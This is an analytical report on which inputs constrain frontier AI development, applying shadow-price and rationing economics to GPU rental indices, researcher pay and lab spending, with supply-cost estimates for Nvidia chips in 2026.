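# What prices, utilization and spending reveal about the scarcest input to frontier AI

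## What it means for an input to bind, and how scarcity shows in prices

Frontier AI models are the most capable general-purpose AI systems of their time. A few companies, known as labs, build them, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. A lab uses computing power, data and the work of skilled researchers to make better models, and it needs money to pay for all three. At any time, one of these inputs may hold progress back more than the others.

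Which input is scarcest has practical consequences. Export controls on chips hurt a lab badly if it lacks chips, and much less if it has chips to spare and too few people who know what to do with them. Forecasts of how far AI systems could speed up AI research also depend on which input is scarcest, since software that does researchers' work adds little where researchers already have more ideas than chips to test them on. Labs publish little about how they divide their resources, but they buy most of them in markets, and outsiders can see some of the prices. Economists have long used prices to work out which resource an economy is short of. The method can mislead, often because people are vague about what being short of something means.

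### What a lab buys and how it combines it

Compute is processing capacity for training, testing and running AI models. Labs usually pay for it by the chip-hour, and the usual chip is a type of processor called a GPU. Data covers text and images from the web, archives that publishers license, and examples that specialists write to order.

*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) models AI development as two steps. In the research step, people and AI agents look for better algorithms, using compute both to run experiments and to run the agents. In the training step, the lab applies those algorithms to a large quantity of compute and data to produce a more capable model. The paper measures research progress by algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a fixed level of capability. By one simple version of this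 measure, the training time needed to match the text-prediction accuracy of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, fell by a factor of 700 between 2019 and 2026.

Any of the inputs can run short. If AI agents write code well but choose research directions badly, human judgement becomes the scarce part of research. If every new idea needs a test that uses a lot of compute, compute for experiments runs short. Cunningham and colleagues report that economists disagree about data. Some expect a lack of high-quality data to slow progress, while others argue that most algorithmic advances let a lab get more out of the data it already has.

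Money determines how much of every other input a lab can buy, but unlike those inputs, it is not used directly in training. Cunningham and colleagues note that labs finance most of their spending from outside investment, so a lab's budget depends more on what investors expect than on what customers currently pay.

A shortage of an input hurts a lab less when the lab can easily use another input instead. Economists measure this with the elasticity of substitution, written s below, which is how readily one input replaces another when their relative price changes. Inputs are called complements when s is below 1, meaning they are hard to swap, and substitutes when it is above 1. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, give a plausible argument for each case. Researchers can save compute by designing and choosing experiments more carefully, which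 makes compute and research labor substitutes. But ideas eventually have to be tested at scale, and more thought can't replace those tests, which makes the two inputs complements. Whitfill and Wu's estimates for four labs fall on both sides of 1.

When inputs are complements, increasing one while the others stay fixed can raise output only up to a limit. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026), like several other recent models, treats AI research as a continuum of tasks that are hard to swap for one another, some of which only humans can do. If s = 0.5 and compute and staff have equal weights and equal starting quantities, doubling compute alone raises research output by a third. Even unlimited compute would at most double output, because the fixed staff become the only constraint.

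### One lab, the industry, and the customers' queue

Statements that AI is "short of compute" run together claims about one lab, about all labs, and about the service that customers get.

A single lab is one buyer among many. When its revenue or funding grows, Cunningham and colleagues point out, it can buy more chips or data without substantially changing their prices. It is limited by its budget or by suppliers selling out. For the industry as a whole, the limit is total supply. Factories make a certain number of chips this year, and if every lab offers more money, the price rises and chips move from one lab to another. Supply does grow fast over time, though labs can only run experiments on chips that already exist. One estimate that Cunningham and colleagues use has the stock of AI chips growing about 3.3-fold a year, and other estimates put growth in the labs' staff at two- to three-fold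 a year between 2023 and 2025.

The same gap exists for researchers. A lab that hires ten experts from a competitor eases its own shortage and creates one at the competitor, but the industry still employs the same people. So one lab may be short of researchers while the industry as a whole is short of chips. Data is a mixed case. Two labs can train on the same archive unless one has bought exclusive rights, but an hour a specialist spends writing examples for one lab is unavailable to the others.

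Serving, which means running a finished model for customers, competes for the same chips as research. A lab that turns users away or limits their use has too few chips for serving. Whether it also has too few for research depends on how freely it can move chips between the two. Epoch AI's *Optimally Allocating Compute Between Inference and Training*, an older post from a research group that tracks AI trends, explains why training compute and serving compute should stay linked. Extra training can make a smaller model perform as well as a larger one, and the smaller model takes less compute to serve. Suppose a lab spends 1 unit of compute on training and 100 on serving, and ten times the training would let it serve at the same quality with a tenth of the compute. It would then need 10 + 10 = 20 units instead of 101. If β orders of magnitude of extra training save α orders of magnitude of serving,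 total compute is lowest when training gets a fraction α / (α + β) of it. Training therefore gets half when the trade is one for one, and two thirds when one order of magnitude of training saves two of serving.

The post is about the cost of a given level of performance, but its logic also applies to the speed of research. A lab that can move chips freely between research and serving will do so until an additional chip is worth the same in either use. A queue of customers and a queue of research jobs then reflect the same shortage. Epoch AI lists reasons this link could fail: the known ways of trading training compute for serving compute may run out, serving may face tighter limits on memory bandwidth, and labs cannot foresee demand for their models. Contracts that oblige a lab to serve customers first would also weaken the link. Even where the link holds, the shortage may come entirely from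 one use. If customer demand doubles the rental price of a GPU, experiments also cost twice as much, although research has not changed.

### The lab's problem, with and without a cap

Algebra makes the idea of a binding input exact. Suppose a lab uses K units of compute, L research staff and D units of data, at prices r, w and q. It chooses the quantities that maximise its progress, F(K, L, D), while keeping its spending, rK + wL + qD, within a budget B.

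Write MK for the progress that one more unit of compute adds, and ML and MD for the same thing in staff and data. If the lab can buy as much as it likes at the going prices, its best plan satisfies

MK / r = ML / w = MD / q = λ

Each ratio is the progress from the last dollar the lab spends on that input. The ratios must be equal, because if a dollar of compute added more progress than a dollar of staff, the lab would move money from staff to compute until the two added the same amount. The common value λ is the progress that one more dollar of budget would add.

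So in this situation only the budget binds, not any single input. If a lab's executives say they need more compute, but suppliers will sell it at the market price, the lab needs more money, and with more money it would buy more of everything.

A high cost share shows that an input is important, but not whether it is scarce. Cunningham and colleagues prove that, for a lab that minimises its costs, each input's cost share (the fraction of total spending that goes to it) equals the percentage by which research effort rises when the lab gets 1% more of that input. The proof uses the condition above and assumes that doubling every input doubles research effort, which they adopt to scale the measure. If compute takes 60% of the budget, then 1% more compute adds 0.6% to research effort and costs 0.6% of the budget. An extra dollar spent on compute therefore raises research effort exactly as much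 as an extra dollar spent on an input with a 5% share.

Matters change when the lab cannot get all the compute it wants. Suppose K cannot exceed some limit. Guyomard and Mahe (1993), in *Producer behaviour under strict rationing and quasi-fixed factors*, whose subject was European farming under milk quotas, note that such limits come either from policy or from market conditions such as an input in fixed supply. Both occur with chips, through export controls in one case and sold-out factories in the other. If the limit bites, the best plan becomes

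MK / λ = r + m, while ML / w = MD / q = λ

The left-hand side of the first equation is the shadow price of compute, which is the dollar value of one more unit to the lab using it. It exceeds the market price r by the gap m because the lab cannot buy that extra unit at r. No market quotes m. The binding input is the one for which another unit would add the most progress per dollar, because the lab cannot get more of it at the going price. In the example that input is compute, and m measures how tightly it binds.

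The theory of rationed buyers helps explain the shadow price. Neary and Roberts (1980), in *The theory of household behaviour under rationing*, analysed rationed households using what they called virtual prices. Squires (2016), in *Firm behavior under quantity controls*, applies the idea to firms. A firm's virtual price is the price at which it would choose the quantity the ration allows if it were not rationed. Squires adds that this price generally differs from the market price, unless the limit happens to equal the firm's best quantity.

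Suppose a lab has $100 million, a GPU-hour costs $2, and s = 1, so a lab that can buy freely always divides its money between inputs in the same proportions. Ignoring data, suppose those proportions are half compute and half staff. Without a cap, the lab buys 25 million GPU-hours for $50 million and spends the other $50 million on staff. If its supplier has only 12.5 million hours to sell, the lab spends $25 million on them and the remaining $75 million on staff. One more hour would then be worth $6 to the lab, because a lab that could buy freely would match $75 million of staff with $75 million of compute, and $75 million spread over 12.5 million hours is $6 an hour. The market price is still $2, so the gap is $4.

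The gap is very sensitive to s. With the same initial even split and the same cap, the shadow price is $18 an hour if compute and staff are hard to swap (s = 0.5), but about $3.50 if they are easy to swap (s = 2). The same shortage at the same market price can therefore be much more serious for one lab than for another, and price lists would not show an outsider the difference.

Guyomard and Mahe show that when one input is capped, a producer's purchases of the other inputs respond less to their own prices. A lab short of chips should therefore cut hiring less when pay rises, so a given scarcity of researchers can raise pay more than it would at a lab with plenty of compute. Relieving one constraint can also make another bind. In *Growth Diagnostics*, a study of why poor countries grow slowly, Hausmann, Rodrik and Velasco (2005) describe how the Dominican Republic got around its main obstacle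 with modest reforms, grew fast for more than a decade, and then had a banking crisis. They argue that as growth continued, the shadow price of the country's weak institutions rose until these may have become the binding constraint. Similarly, a lab that suddenly receives a large new cluster of chips can expect the shadow price of its staff to rise, and staff may become its binding constraint, especially if s is low.

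### Prices above cost, rationing, and changes in spending

Shadow prices are not published, so outsiders have to infer them from other evidence. *Growth Diagnostics* is the best-known attempt to do this systematically. It advises reformers to look for the constraint with the largest effect on growth, which may not be the largest distortion, and to judge how tight a constraint is by how much people will pay to get around it.

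Brazil and El Salvador show why the quantity of an input is a poor guide to its scarcity. Both countries saved little in the 1990s, and investment averaged about 21% of output in Brazil and 17% in El Salvador. Only Brazil, however, was paying heavily for savings. In 1998 its inflation-adjusted overnight interest rate exceeded 30%, and foreign lenders demanded over 12 percentage points above the benchmark rate. El Salvador had the lowest lending rates of 16 Latin American countries, and its banks held more money than local firms wanted to borrow. When Salvadorans abroad began sending home much more money, domestic saving fell by almost as much as these transfers rose, and investment hardly changed. Hausmann and colleagues conclude that Brazil was short of savings and that El Salvador was short of investments worth making.

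The same caution applies to labs. A lab that spends little on data may lack data, or it may have no use for more. If it lacks data, it would pay a high price for more, and getting more would make a difference.

In compute markets, scarcity shows in prices as the gap between what a chip-hour rents for and the full cost of supplying it, including the chip, the building, the electricity and a normal return on the investment. This gap is the scarcity rent, and it differs from the gap m in the lab's problem. Suppose a chip-hour in the example above costs $1.50 to supply. While the provider charges $2, the scarcity rent is 50 cents, and m is the further $4 that the lab would pay for another hour but nobody collects. If the provider raises its price until demand matches supply, the lab goes back to spending half its budget, $50 million, on the 12.5 million hours that exist, and the price settles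 at $4. The lab then gets every hour it wants at that price, so m is zero and, by the definition above, compute no longer binds for that lab. If all labs are in this position, the industry has no more chips than before, and its shortage now appears as a scarcity rent of $2.50.

The test for one lab compares the shadow price with the market price, while the test for the industry compares the market price with the cost of supply. Applying the first test in a market with flexible prices will reveal no shortage at any lab, however few chips there are.

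A price above cost can also come from market power. Whitfill and Wu observe that the market for AI GPUs is not competitive, since Nvidia holds a very large share of it. A dominant seller charges more than cost even when it could easily make more chips. Queues suggest scarcity, because a seller free to choose its price has little reason to leave buyers waiting. New capacity also helps separate the two explanations, because it should shrink a scarcity rent but may not shrink a markup that comes from dominance.

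Queues matter because many sellers do not let prices move. Cloud companies publish price lists and sign contracts that fix rates for years. According to Holden (2025), a firm whose price stays fixed while its costs rise sells only until the next unit would cost as much as it brings in, which leaves some buyers without. The Becker Friedman Institute's *Pricing and Production Without The Invisible Hand* (2026) summarises a model built on the same principle, in which sales at a posted price equal the smaller of what firms have produced and what customers demand. Such a market is rationed or slack nearly all the time, and supply matches demand only by coincidence. A flat rental price is therefore weak evidence of plentiful compute, because the seller may be turning buyers away.

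In the model that the Becker Friedman Institute describes, households that find one product sold out spend their money on others. Labs can do the same when chips are rationed. In the example above, the cap on chips raised the staff budget from $50 million to $75 million. If many labs with plenty of money and too few chips try to hire researchers at once, pay will soar, and an observer who sees only the pay will conclude that researchers are scarce. They may be by then, but the shortage of chips will have caused it.

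Resale can reveal a hidden price. Squires shows that when regulators let firms trade their quotas, the price of a quota settles at the value of the extra unit it allows, which makes the rent hidden by rationing visible. Chips have a rough equivalent where the holder of a long contract may sublet unused hours. If the sublet rate is well above the contract rate, the difference approximates the gap m for the buyers who missed out. Inside a lab, teams wait for time on a shared cluster and no money changes hands, but scarce things still have an implicit price. *Shadow Prices*, a reference entry, illustrates this with a worker's hours of leisure. For a research team, the implicit price is the value of the work it puts off while it waits.

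### What happens to cost shares when a price changes

Scarcity leaves its last trace in the way labs divide their money. Whitfill and Wu use a standard formula in which s stays constant, and derive from it how a cost-minimising lab adjusts its mix of compute and staff when prices change. Multiplying their result through by the prices gives a rule for spending:

compute spending / staff spending = c × (r / w)^(1 − s)

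Here c is a constant that reflects how much research relies on compute, r is the price of compute and w is the wage. The exponent reflects two opposing effects. When compute becomes more expensive relative to staff, the lab pays more for each unit but buys fewer units. If s is below 1, the lab cuts back too little to offset the higher price, so compute takes more of the budget, while if s is above 1, the cutback more than offsets the higher price and compute takes less.

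Suppose a lab spends equally on compute and staff, so that c = 1 in suitable units, and the price of compute then doubles relative to the wage. At s = 0.5, the ratio of compute spending to staff spending rises to 2^0.5, or about 1.41, and compute's share rises from 50% to about 59%. The lab uses about 29% less compute per researcher. At s = 2, the ratio falls to 2^(−1), or 0.5, compute's share falls to about 33%, and the lab uses 75% less compute per researcher. At s = 1, compute's share stays at 50%.

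The rule also works in reverse. If compute becomes half as expensive relative to staff, its share falls to about 41% at s = 0.5 and rises to about 67% at s = 2. A rising compute share could therefore mean either that compute has become scarcer and is hard to replace, or that it has become cheaper and is easy to use in place of people. Telling these apart requires some idea of s.

The constant c can also change. A new training method that needs more computation per idea will raise compute's share even if no price changes. It is also unclear which price belongs in the formula. In Whitfill and Wu's data for 2014 to 2024, the price of a given amount of computation fell steeply relative to wages. But if useful experiments have to approach the size of the newest model, each one needs more computation every year, and by their figures the price of an experiment rose faster than wages. Nobody knows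 how much experiments really have to grow, which is largely why *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026) calls the evidence on compute as a bottleneck mixed.

The rule also assumes that the lab can buy as much as it wants at the price in the formula, so it can be badly misleading under rationing. In the example with the cap, compute's recorded share fell from 50% to 25% when compute became scarce, because the lab could not spend the money. The gap is wider at s = 0.5, where the accounts would show compute at 25% but 1% more compute would add 0.75% to research output. Cunningham and colleagues suggest that where labs do not minimise costs exactly, shares still reveal what the labs believe about the value of each input. That is fair for ordinary errors of judgement, but not for a lab that knows what chips are worth and cannot get them.

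### The pattern to expect from each shortage

Each trace of scarcity has more than one explanation, so the useful evidence lies in combinations. Santos and Hani's *Diagnosing Human Capital as a Binding Constraint to Growth* reduces the method of Hausmann and his co-workers to four signals and uses them to test whether a country lacks skilled workers. If an input binds, its price should be high, output should rise when more of it arrives, firms should be working to get around the shortage, and firms that need little of it should do better than firms that need a lot. Santos and Hani stress that an input binds only when it is scarcer than the inputs used alongside it.

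These signals apply fairly directly to AI. A shortage of compute should push labs to build their own chips, pay for capacity years in advance, and develop methods that use less computation. It should also favour companies whose products need little compute. A shortage of researchers should lead labs to buy whole companies for their staff and hand more research to AI agents. A shortage of data should lead them to generate artificial data. But running agents and generating data both take compute, so using them to get round a shortage of researchers or data adds to the demand for chips.

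The test for whether money is the scarcest input is modelled on Brazil. A lab that lacks money above all will pay high interest or give up a large ownership share for each dollar it raises, and it will cut back on every input together. If a lab raises money easily but struggles to spend it, it resembles El Salvador's banks, and something other than money is holding it back.

The table shows the pattern that would appear if only one input were scarce. Occupancy is the share of a cluster's chips that are rented or assigned to a job, and s is the elasticity of substitution between the scarce input and the other inputs.

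| Evidence | Compute scarce | Researchers scarce | Data scarce | Money scarce |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPU rental prices | Well above supply cost, for older chips too; waiting lists where prices are fixed | Near supply cost, unless unspent staff budgets flow into chips | Near supply cost | Falling towards running cost as labs cut orders |
| Utilization | Occupancy near its ceiling; research jobs queue; customers face usage limits | Chips idle, or busy with experiments of little value | Chips free; more training on the same data adds little | Labs' own chips busy; cloud companies' chips unrented |
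| Researchers' pay | Rising only where money that cannot buy chips flows into hiring; highest for people who save compute | Rising faster than chip prices, with no queue for chips | Flat for model researchers; rising for specialists who write data | Flat or falling; hiring freezes |
| Data prices | Flat, unless unspent compute budgets flow into data | Flat, unless unspent staff budgets flow into data | Rising; labs pay extra for exclusive rights | Falling; licences lapse |
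| Spending | Cash and prepayments build up during rationing; once prices adjust, compute's share rises if s < 1 and falls if s > 1 | Staff share rises if s < 1 and falls if s > 1 | Data's share rises if s < 1 and falls if s > 1 | Cuts to every input at once; costly finance |

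## GPU rental prices

The hourly rent of a GPU is the closest thing to a public market price for compute, but it varies with the length and size of the contract. Prices for a chip rented for one night, the same chip leased for a year and 40,000 chips reserved for five years can move in opposite directions for months. Frontier labs mostly sign long contracts, for which sellers publish the least price information.

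Most of the data cover four Nvidia chips: the H100 and H200, from the Hopper generation, and the B200 and B300, from the newer Blackwell generation. The H100 has the longest record.

### Who rents, and for how long

SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* (2026) sorts rentals into three segments by length of commitment. SemiAnalysis is a chip-industry research firm that matches AI labs with cloud companies that have GPUs to rent, so it sees many negotiations firsthand. It also sells data on this market.

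The short-term segment covers spot rental, on-demand rental and contracts under three months. Much of this capacity is what providers have left after longer deals, although firms such as Runpod and Lambda specialise in short-term rental. Spot rental is cheap because the provider can take the chip back at any time. *Cloud GPU Rental Price Index* (Sarı, 2026), which tracks posted prices at 75 providers, found a median spot discount of about 46% in November 2026 for most chips released since 2020. Spot rental suits jobs that can save their progress and restart, but is a poor fit for services with paying customers.

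Contracts of three months to about three years account for more of the spending. Smaller labs and startups that build AI products mostly sign for one to three years. One-year leases also attract customers outside the AI industry and overflow demand from the largest buyers, so SemiAnalysis considers them the most sensitive indicator of a tightening market.

Frontier labs dominate the four- to five-year deals. A typical one covers 50 or 100 megawatts of data-centre capacity, enough for roughly 24,000 or 48,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs. The lab gets a large block of compute at a known rate and a say in the cluster's design. The provider can borrow from a bank against the signed contract for the same term and lock in an annual return, usually in the teens. Sometimes a hyperscaler signs the lease and resells the compute to the lab, since lenders trust a hyperscaler more than a neocloud. In 2026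 Anthropic committed about $45 billion to the neocloud Nscale and $35 billion to Lambda, according to IT-Online's *Despite record AI growth, neoclouds’ finances are under pressure* (2026).

Short commitments normally cost more per hour because the provider bears the risk of an empty machine afterwards. *A100 monthly rental prices catch up on October 9* (2026), from the Shanghai Metals Market (SMM), shows this difference in north-western China. A one-year lease on a server with eight H100s cost 87,000 yuan a month there in October 2026, about 15% more than the four- to five-year contracts that providers offered in August. Part of that gap may reflect two months of rising prices.

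The market segments are connected. SemiAnalysis reports that in early 2026, labs with large long-term deals also rented in the shorter-term market because their new clusters were not ready, and renewed old H100 leases instead of letting the chips return to the market. The one-year rate is therefore relevant to frontier labs, even though they buy most of their compute in other ways, because some of them paid it for their last few thousand chips.

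Unlike negotiated prices, posted prices tend to stay flat for long periods and then change suddenly. An on-demand provider usually sets one price, leaves it alone for months, and watches how many of its chips customers rent. If too many are unrented, it cuts the price. If all are rented, it raises the price to the point where it expects customers to start leaving. SemiAnalysis therefore concludes that utilization, meaning the share of chips rented, reflects changes in on-demand demand faster than posted prices do.

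Nebius, an Amsterdam-based neocloud, raised its on-demand price for an H100 by 31% in May 2026, from $2.95 to $3.85 an hour, according to Ludwig, Kurschat and Schneider (2026) in *Nebius-Aktie stark*. One-year contract rents had been climbing since January, but Nebius's list price had not changed for about four months. From 1 October it charged $4.50, according to Asianet Newsable's *NBIS Stock Rallies As Neocloud Operator Hikes Prices* (2026).

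Occupancy is a quicker indicator, but it cannot go above 100%. SemiAnalysis found on-demand capacity sold out across all GPU types in early 2026, after which further tightening could still appear in delivery times but not in occupancy. Customers ordering new Blackwell clusters had to wait until June or July, and buyers had already booked all the capacity coming online before August or September.

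### Rents from 2023 to late 2026

SemiAnalysis' *GPU Spot-Contract Composite Index methodology* comes with a price history for the H100. The contract column below shows the range of the middle half of surveyed one-year rents for customers who prepay about a quarter. The composite averages prices across many kinds of seller.

| Period | Composite | On-demand | One-year contract |
|---|---|---|---|
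| First half of 2023 | – | – | $2.70–3.40 |
| Second half of 2023 | $6.62 | – | $2.65–3.30 |
| Second quarter of 2024 | $4.77 | $3.90 | $2.20–2.50 |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | $3.91 | $2.85–3.15 | $1.90–2.10 |
| Second quarter of 2025 | $3.34 | $2.50–3.00 | $1.80–2.10 |
| October 2025 | $2.84 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.45–1.95 |
| January 2026 | $2.82 | $2.20–3.00 | $1.50–2.05 |
| February 2026 | $2.83 | Sold out | $1.80–2.35 |
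| March 2026 | $2.80 | Sold out | $2.00–2.70 |
| April 2026 | – | Sold out | $2.10–2.70 |

During the 2023 shortage, the composite was more than twice the rent in a one-year contract, so customers without a contract paid heavily for access. Supply then caught up, and an older SemiAnalysis article described a buyers' market in which many GPU clouds competed for mostly the same customers. Between the second half of 2023 and October 2025, the composite fell by 57% and the midpoint of the contract range fell by 43%, to $1.70.

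The midpoint of the contract range for H100 rentals rose 38% in five months, to $2.35 in March 2026, and reached $2.40 in April. Demand for H100s had held firm in late 2025 and accelerated in January. Most observers had expected rents to keep falling because Blackwell chips do more work per dollar.

By March 2026, that rise had only brought the one-year rent back to its level in the second quarter of 2024, still well below its 2023 level. But it is unusual for an ageing chip to regain an earlier price. SemiAnalysis describes customers renewing H100 leases at exactly the rate they had agreed two or three years before, and some of the new leases run to 2028.

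Other measures cover the later months. Leodex's *H100 GPU rental rates retreat after May spike, Bloomberg Terminal index shows* (2026) reports that an H100 price from the index firm Ornn peaked at $2.94 on 25 May and then fell 3% to 9%. EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026) reports that an index of completed neocloud rentals stood at $2.74 in mid-October, up 4.6% in 30 days. If the two measures are roughly comparable, H100 rents rose steeply until May and then stayed roughly flat for the next five months.

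Blackwell rents kept rising for longer. The Business Times' *Asia data centres sound out US clients to replace China demand* (2026) cites figures from Liquid Compute, a New York startup building a compute exchange. Renting a B300 cost $4.55 an hour in late 2025 and $7.72 at the end of October 2026. By late November the price had fallen to $7.19, still 58% higher than a year earlier.

### Why the indices disagree

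The indices conflict most sharply over the first quarter of 2026. While the SemiAnalysis contract index was climbing, Ornn's index showed H100 and B200 rents falling to about 23% below their January level, according to a Russian-language article, *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia* (2026). Ornn's index did not recover until April and May. The data reached the press through the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz.

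Reported prices for the B200 differ just as widely. *GPU Spot Prices Surge 114% in Six Weeks* (Tunguz, 2026) cites Ornn's prices of $2.31 an hour in early March and $4.95 in late April. *Какая амортизация GPU?* (2026) cites another index firm, Silicon Data, which had the B200 at just under $5 in January and at $5.50 to $5.80 in August. The price therefore rose about a sixth in seven months according to Silicon Data, but more than doubled in six weeks according to Ornn.

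| Measure | What it counts | H100 | Blackwell chips | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SemiAnalysis one-year contract | Monthly survey of over 100 buyers, sellers and providers | $1.70 in Oct 2025; $2.35 in Mar 2026 (up 38%) | – | SemiAnalysis |
| SemiAnalysis composite | Hourly weighted mean of cloud and marketplace prices, blended with the survey for the H100 | $2.84 in Oct 2025; $2.80 in Mar 2026 (down 1%) | B200: $3.68 in Apr 2026 | SemiAnalysis |
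| Ornn | Daily index of spot rentals | Down about 23% in early 2026; up 35% from Jan to Oct | B200: $2.31 in early Mar; $4.95 in late Apr | *ИИ возвращает в строй старые видеокарты Nvidia*; Asianet Newsable; Tunguz |
| Silicon Data | Rental rates by chip model | Just under $2 in Jan; close to $3 in Aug | B200: just under $5 in Jan; $5.50–5.80 in Aug | *Какая амортизация GPU?* |
| AIMultiple | Median of posted on-demand prices | $3.92 in Nov | B200: $7.99; B300: $9.32 | Sarı |
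| Neocloud transactions | Completed rentals, with more weight on large ones | $2.74 in mid-Oct | – | EconoTimes |
| Liquid Compute | Prices at over 200 data-centre companies | – | B300: $7.72 at end of Oct; $7.19 in late Nov | The Business Times |

Much of the conflict between the indices probably arises because they cover different products. One-year contracts are usually for whole servers, while spot rentals are often for a few leftover chips. In China in the autumn of 2026, rents for full servers surged while single H100s became hard to rent out, because long contracts and bulk deals absorbed demand first. According to SMM's *910B4 Breaks 20,000, H800 Hits New Low*, single-card prices increasingly include a discount for being hard to trade. The same split in the American market would make a contract index rise while a spot index fell. It would also fit the conditions of early 2026, when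 buyers could find almost no clusters to rent.

Sellers' choices may have had a similar effect. In a tightening market, providers move their best capacity into long contracts, as neoclouds did in early 2026, and leave less desirable capacity on the spot market. An index that averages spot prices can then fall even though no individual chip has become cheaper to rent. This is a guess about Ornn's data, and checking it would require the underlying trades.

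Asking prices also differ from the prices customers pay. In mid-October the median advertised H100 rate was $3.53, against $2.74 for completed neocloud rentals. EconoTimes cautions that the two figures use different data and time windows, so the 79-cent gap is not a measured discount. Advertised machines may also be unavailable. When Sarı checked stock on 5 November, providers confirmed availability for only 30% of H100 listings, 15% of B200 listings and 10% of B300 listings. He notes that the rest include listings of unknown status, so actual availability may be higher.

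The design of the SemiAnalysis composite helps explain how it stayed within a few cents of $2.80 while one-year rents rose by more than a third. The index gives more weight to hyperscalers, which charge more and serve mainly large companies, than to neoclouds and marketplaces. It rejects implausibly large price jumps, carries a seller's last price forward when data is missing, and blends in new survey results gradually. These rules protect the index against errors and manipulation.

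Chips sold under one name, such as B200, come with different memory sizes, network connections and support. Sarı found H200 listings from $2.09 an hour at a small provider to $13.78 at Microsoft Azure. In early 2026 customers competed to pay $14 an hour for spot B200s at Amazon's cloud, around the time Ornn's price for the same chip was $2.31. Tunguz observes that prices at different providers were close together in September 2025 and had spread out widely by April. Indices that draw on different providers show similar prices in a calm market and diverge in a shortage, so a wide gap between them is a sign of market stress.

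Press reports also disagree about how much rents have risen. The Russian article on Ornn's data has the H100 up 54% since January and the H200 up 143%, whereas Asianet Newsable gives 35% and 160%. Asianet Newsable also reports that rents were 9% to 143% above what they would have been if GPUs lost value evenly over six years. The increases in the Russian article cover the same range, so it may have mistaken the gap from that schedule for the rise since January. That would explain the H100 figures, because a chip that was due to lose about an eighth of its rental value but gained 35% would be about 54% above schedule. It would not explain the H200 figures, because a chip up 160% must be more than 160% above a falling schedule. Either one of the reports contains an error or they used different dates.

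In late 2026, S&P Global Energy launched daily Platts assessments that define rental prices more precisely, specifying the chip model, country, type of service and time of day. They cover only on-demand and interruptible rental, so they leave out the negotiated contracts through which labs get most of their compute.

The direction of GPU rental prices in 2026 is clearer than their level. Ornn and Silicon Data both put the H100 well above its January price by late summer or autumn, and Liquid Compute puts the B300 far above its price a year earlier. The one-year contract rate is the best single series for judging what frontier labs lack, because labs use that market to top up their computing capacity and the rate is based on signed deals. Its weakness is that SemiAnalysis, which compiles the index, also takes part in the deals.

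Tunguz also claims that spot prices lead contract prices by about 90 days. But in 2026, H100 contract prices rose first, starting in January, while Ornn's spot price stayed roughly stable until early May and then climbed.

### What an hour costs to supply

To find the scarcity rent in these prices, one needs the cost of supplying an hour, which a simple formula estimates:

hourly supply cost = (purchase price × (cost of capital + depreciation) + yearly running cost) / (8,760 × occupancy)

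A GPU's owner must earn a return on the money tied up in the chip and recover the value it loses each year. Both amounts depend on the purchase price. Only rented hours bring in money, so the owner must cover both from the hours the chip is rented out of the 8,760 in a year.

The B300 is the best chip to test because both its server price and its rent are available for late 2026. *Nvidia cracks down on overseas cloud AI GPU rentals for China*, from Tom's Hardware, reports that a B300 "rack" sells for about $600,000 outside China. This almost certainly refers to the standard eight-GPU server, since the price is far too low for one of Nvidia's 72-GPU racks. That makes it $75,000 per GPU. A 15% cost of capital is in the middle of the returns that SemiAnalysis reports for long-term deals. Depreciation over a six-year useful life is 16.7% a year.

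Running costs need an assumption. The sizes of the long-term deals imply about 2.1 kilowatts of data-centre capacity per GPU. At $240 a month for each kilowatt, to cover the building, electricity and staff, that comes to $6,000 a year. With 90% occupancy:

($75,000 × (0.15 + 0.167) + $6,000) / (8,760 × 0.9) = $29,750 / 7,884 = $3.77 an hour

The useful life is the most disputed input. *Какая амортизация GPU?* notes that some analysts consider three years more accurate than six. With a three-year life, annual depreciation doubles to 33.3% and the supply cost rises to $5.36. The table shows the scarcity rent per hour, calculated by subtracting each supply cost from three market rates.

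| B300 rate, November 2026 | Price | Scarcity rent, six-year life | Scarcity rent, three-year life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Median posted price for reserved capacity, from Sarı | $5.02 | $1.25 | –$0.34 |
| Liquid Compute index, from The Business Times | $7.19 | $3.42 | $1.83 |
| Median posted on-demand price, from Sarı | $9.32 | $5.55 | $3.96 |

The on-demand row overstates the rent because on-demand chips sit idle more often. At 60% occupancy, the supply cost is $5.66 with a six-year life and $8.04 with a three-year life, which leaves a rent of $3.66 or $1.28. The server price also excludes the network and storage that a cluster needs. If these add 20%, the cost at 90% occupancy rises to $4.38 with a six-year life or $6.28 with a three-year life. Both are still below the Liquid Compute rate.

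The formula also overstates costs in one way, because it applies the full cost of capital to the purchase price every year even though depreciation reduces the capital tied up. Equal payments on a six-year loan at 15% would come to 26.4% of the purchase price each year instead of 31.7%, which would lower the supply cost to $3.27.

A B300 rented at the index price in November 2026 earned a scarcity rent of perhaps $1 to $4 an hour. Reserved capacity earned much less, and possibly nothing. The rates labs pay on five-year deals for tens of thousands of chips are not public, but if providers earn a percentage return in the teens on those deals, the labs are paying close to the supply cost in this calculation. Customers who did not commit early pay most of the visible scarcity rent.

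IntuitionLabs, a consultancy, roughly estimates that buying an H100 becomes cheaper than renting one after 18 to 24 months of continuous use, including power and cooling. Rent therefore covers running costs and pays back 50% to 67% of the purchase price each year. A supplier needs to earn 32% of the price a year if the chip lasts six years and 48% if it lasts three, so this estimate also implies that rent is above cost. In the B300 example, the Liquid Compute rate pays back the price of the server in about 18 months.

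Part of the scarcity rent may already be in the purchase price. The formula includes the $600,000 server price as a cost, which it is for a neocloud, but that price includes the profit margins of Nvidia and the server maker. The same server reportedly sold for $2.8 million in China, where export controls block legal sales, though it costs no more to make. The seller of a smuggled server therefore collects the scarcity rent before anyone rents it out.

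In China, rents for older chips may not cover the cost of buying them at current prices. A seller asked 3.4 million yuan for an H100 server in September 2026, and the highest monthly rent for one in the Yangtze River Delta was 85,000 yuan, according to SMM's *Index consolidates, H200 rental spot budget anchored at 134,000*. That rent comes to 1.02 million yuan a year, or 30% of the asking price. A new owner would need 32% for capital and depreciation alone, before paying for electricity, even if the server lasted six more years, which few people would expect of an H100. SMM cautions that a single quote cannot represent the whole market. Taken at face value, though, these figures would mean that a new buyer earns no scarcity rent in a market that is plainly short of chips, while an owner who bought before prices rose earns a large one.

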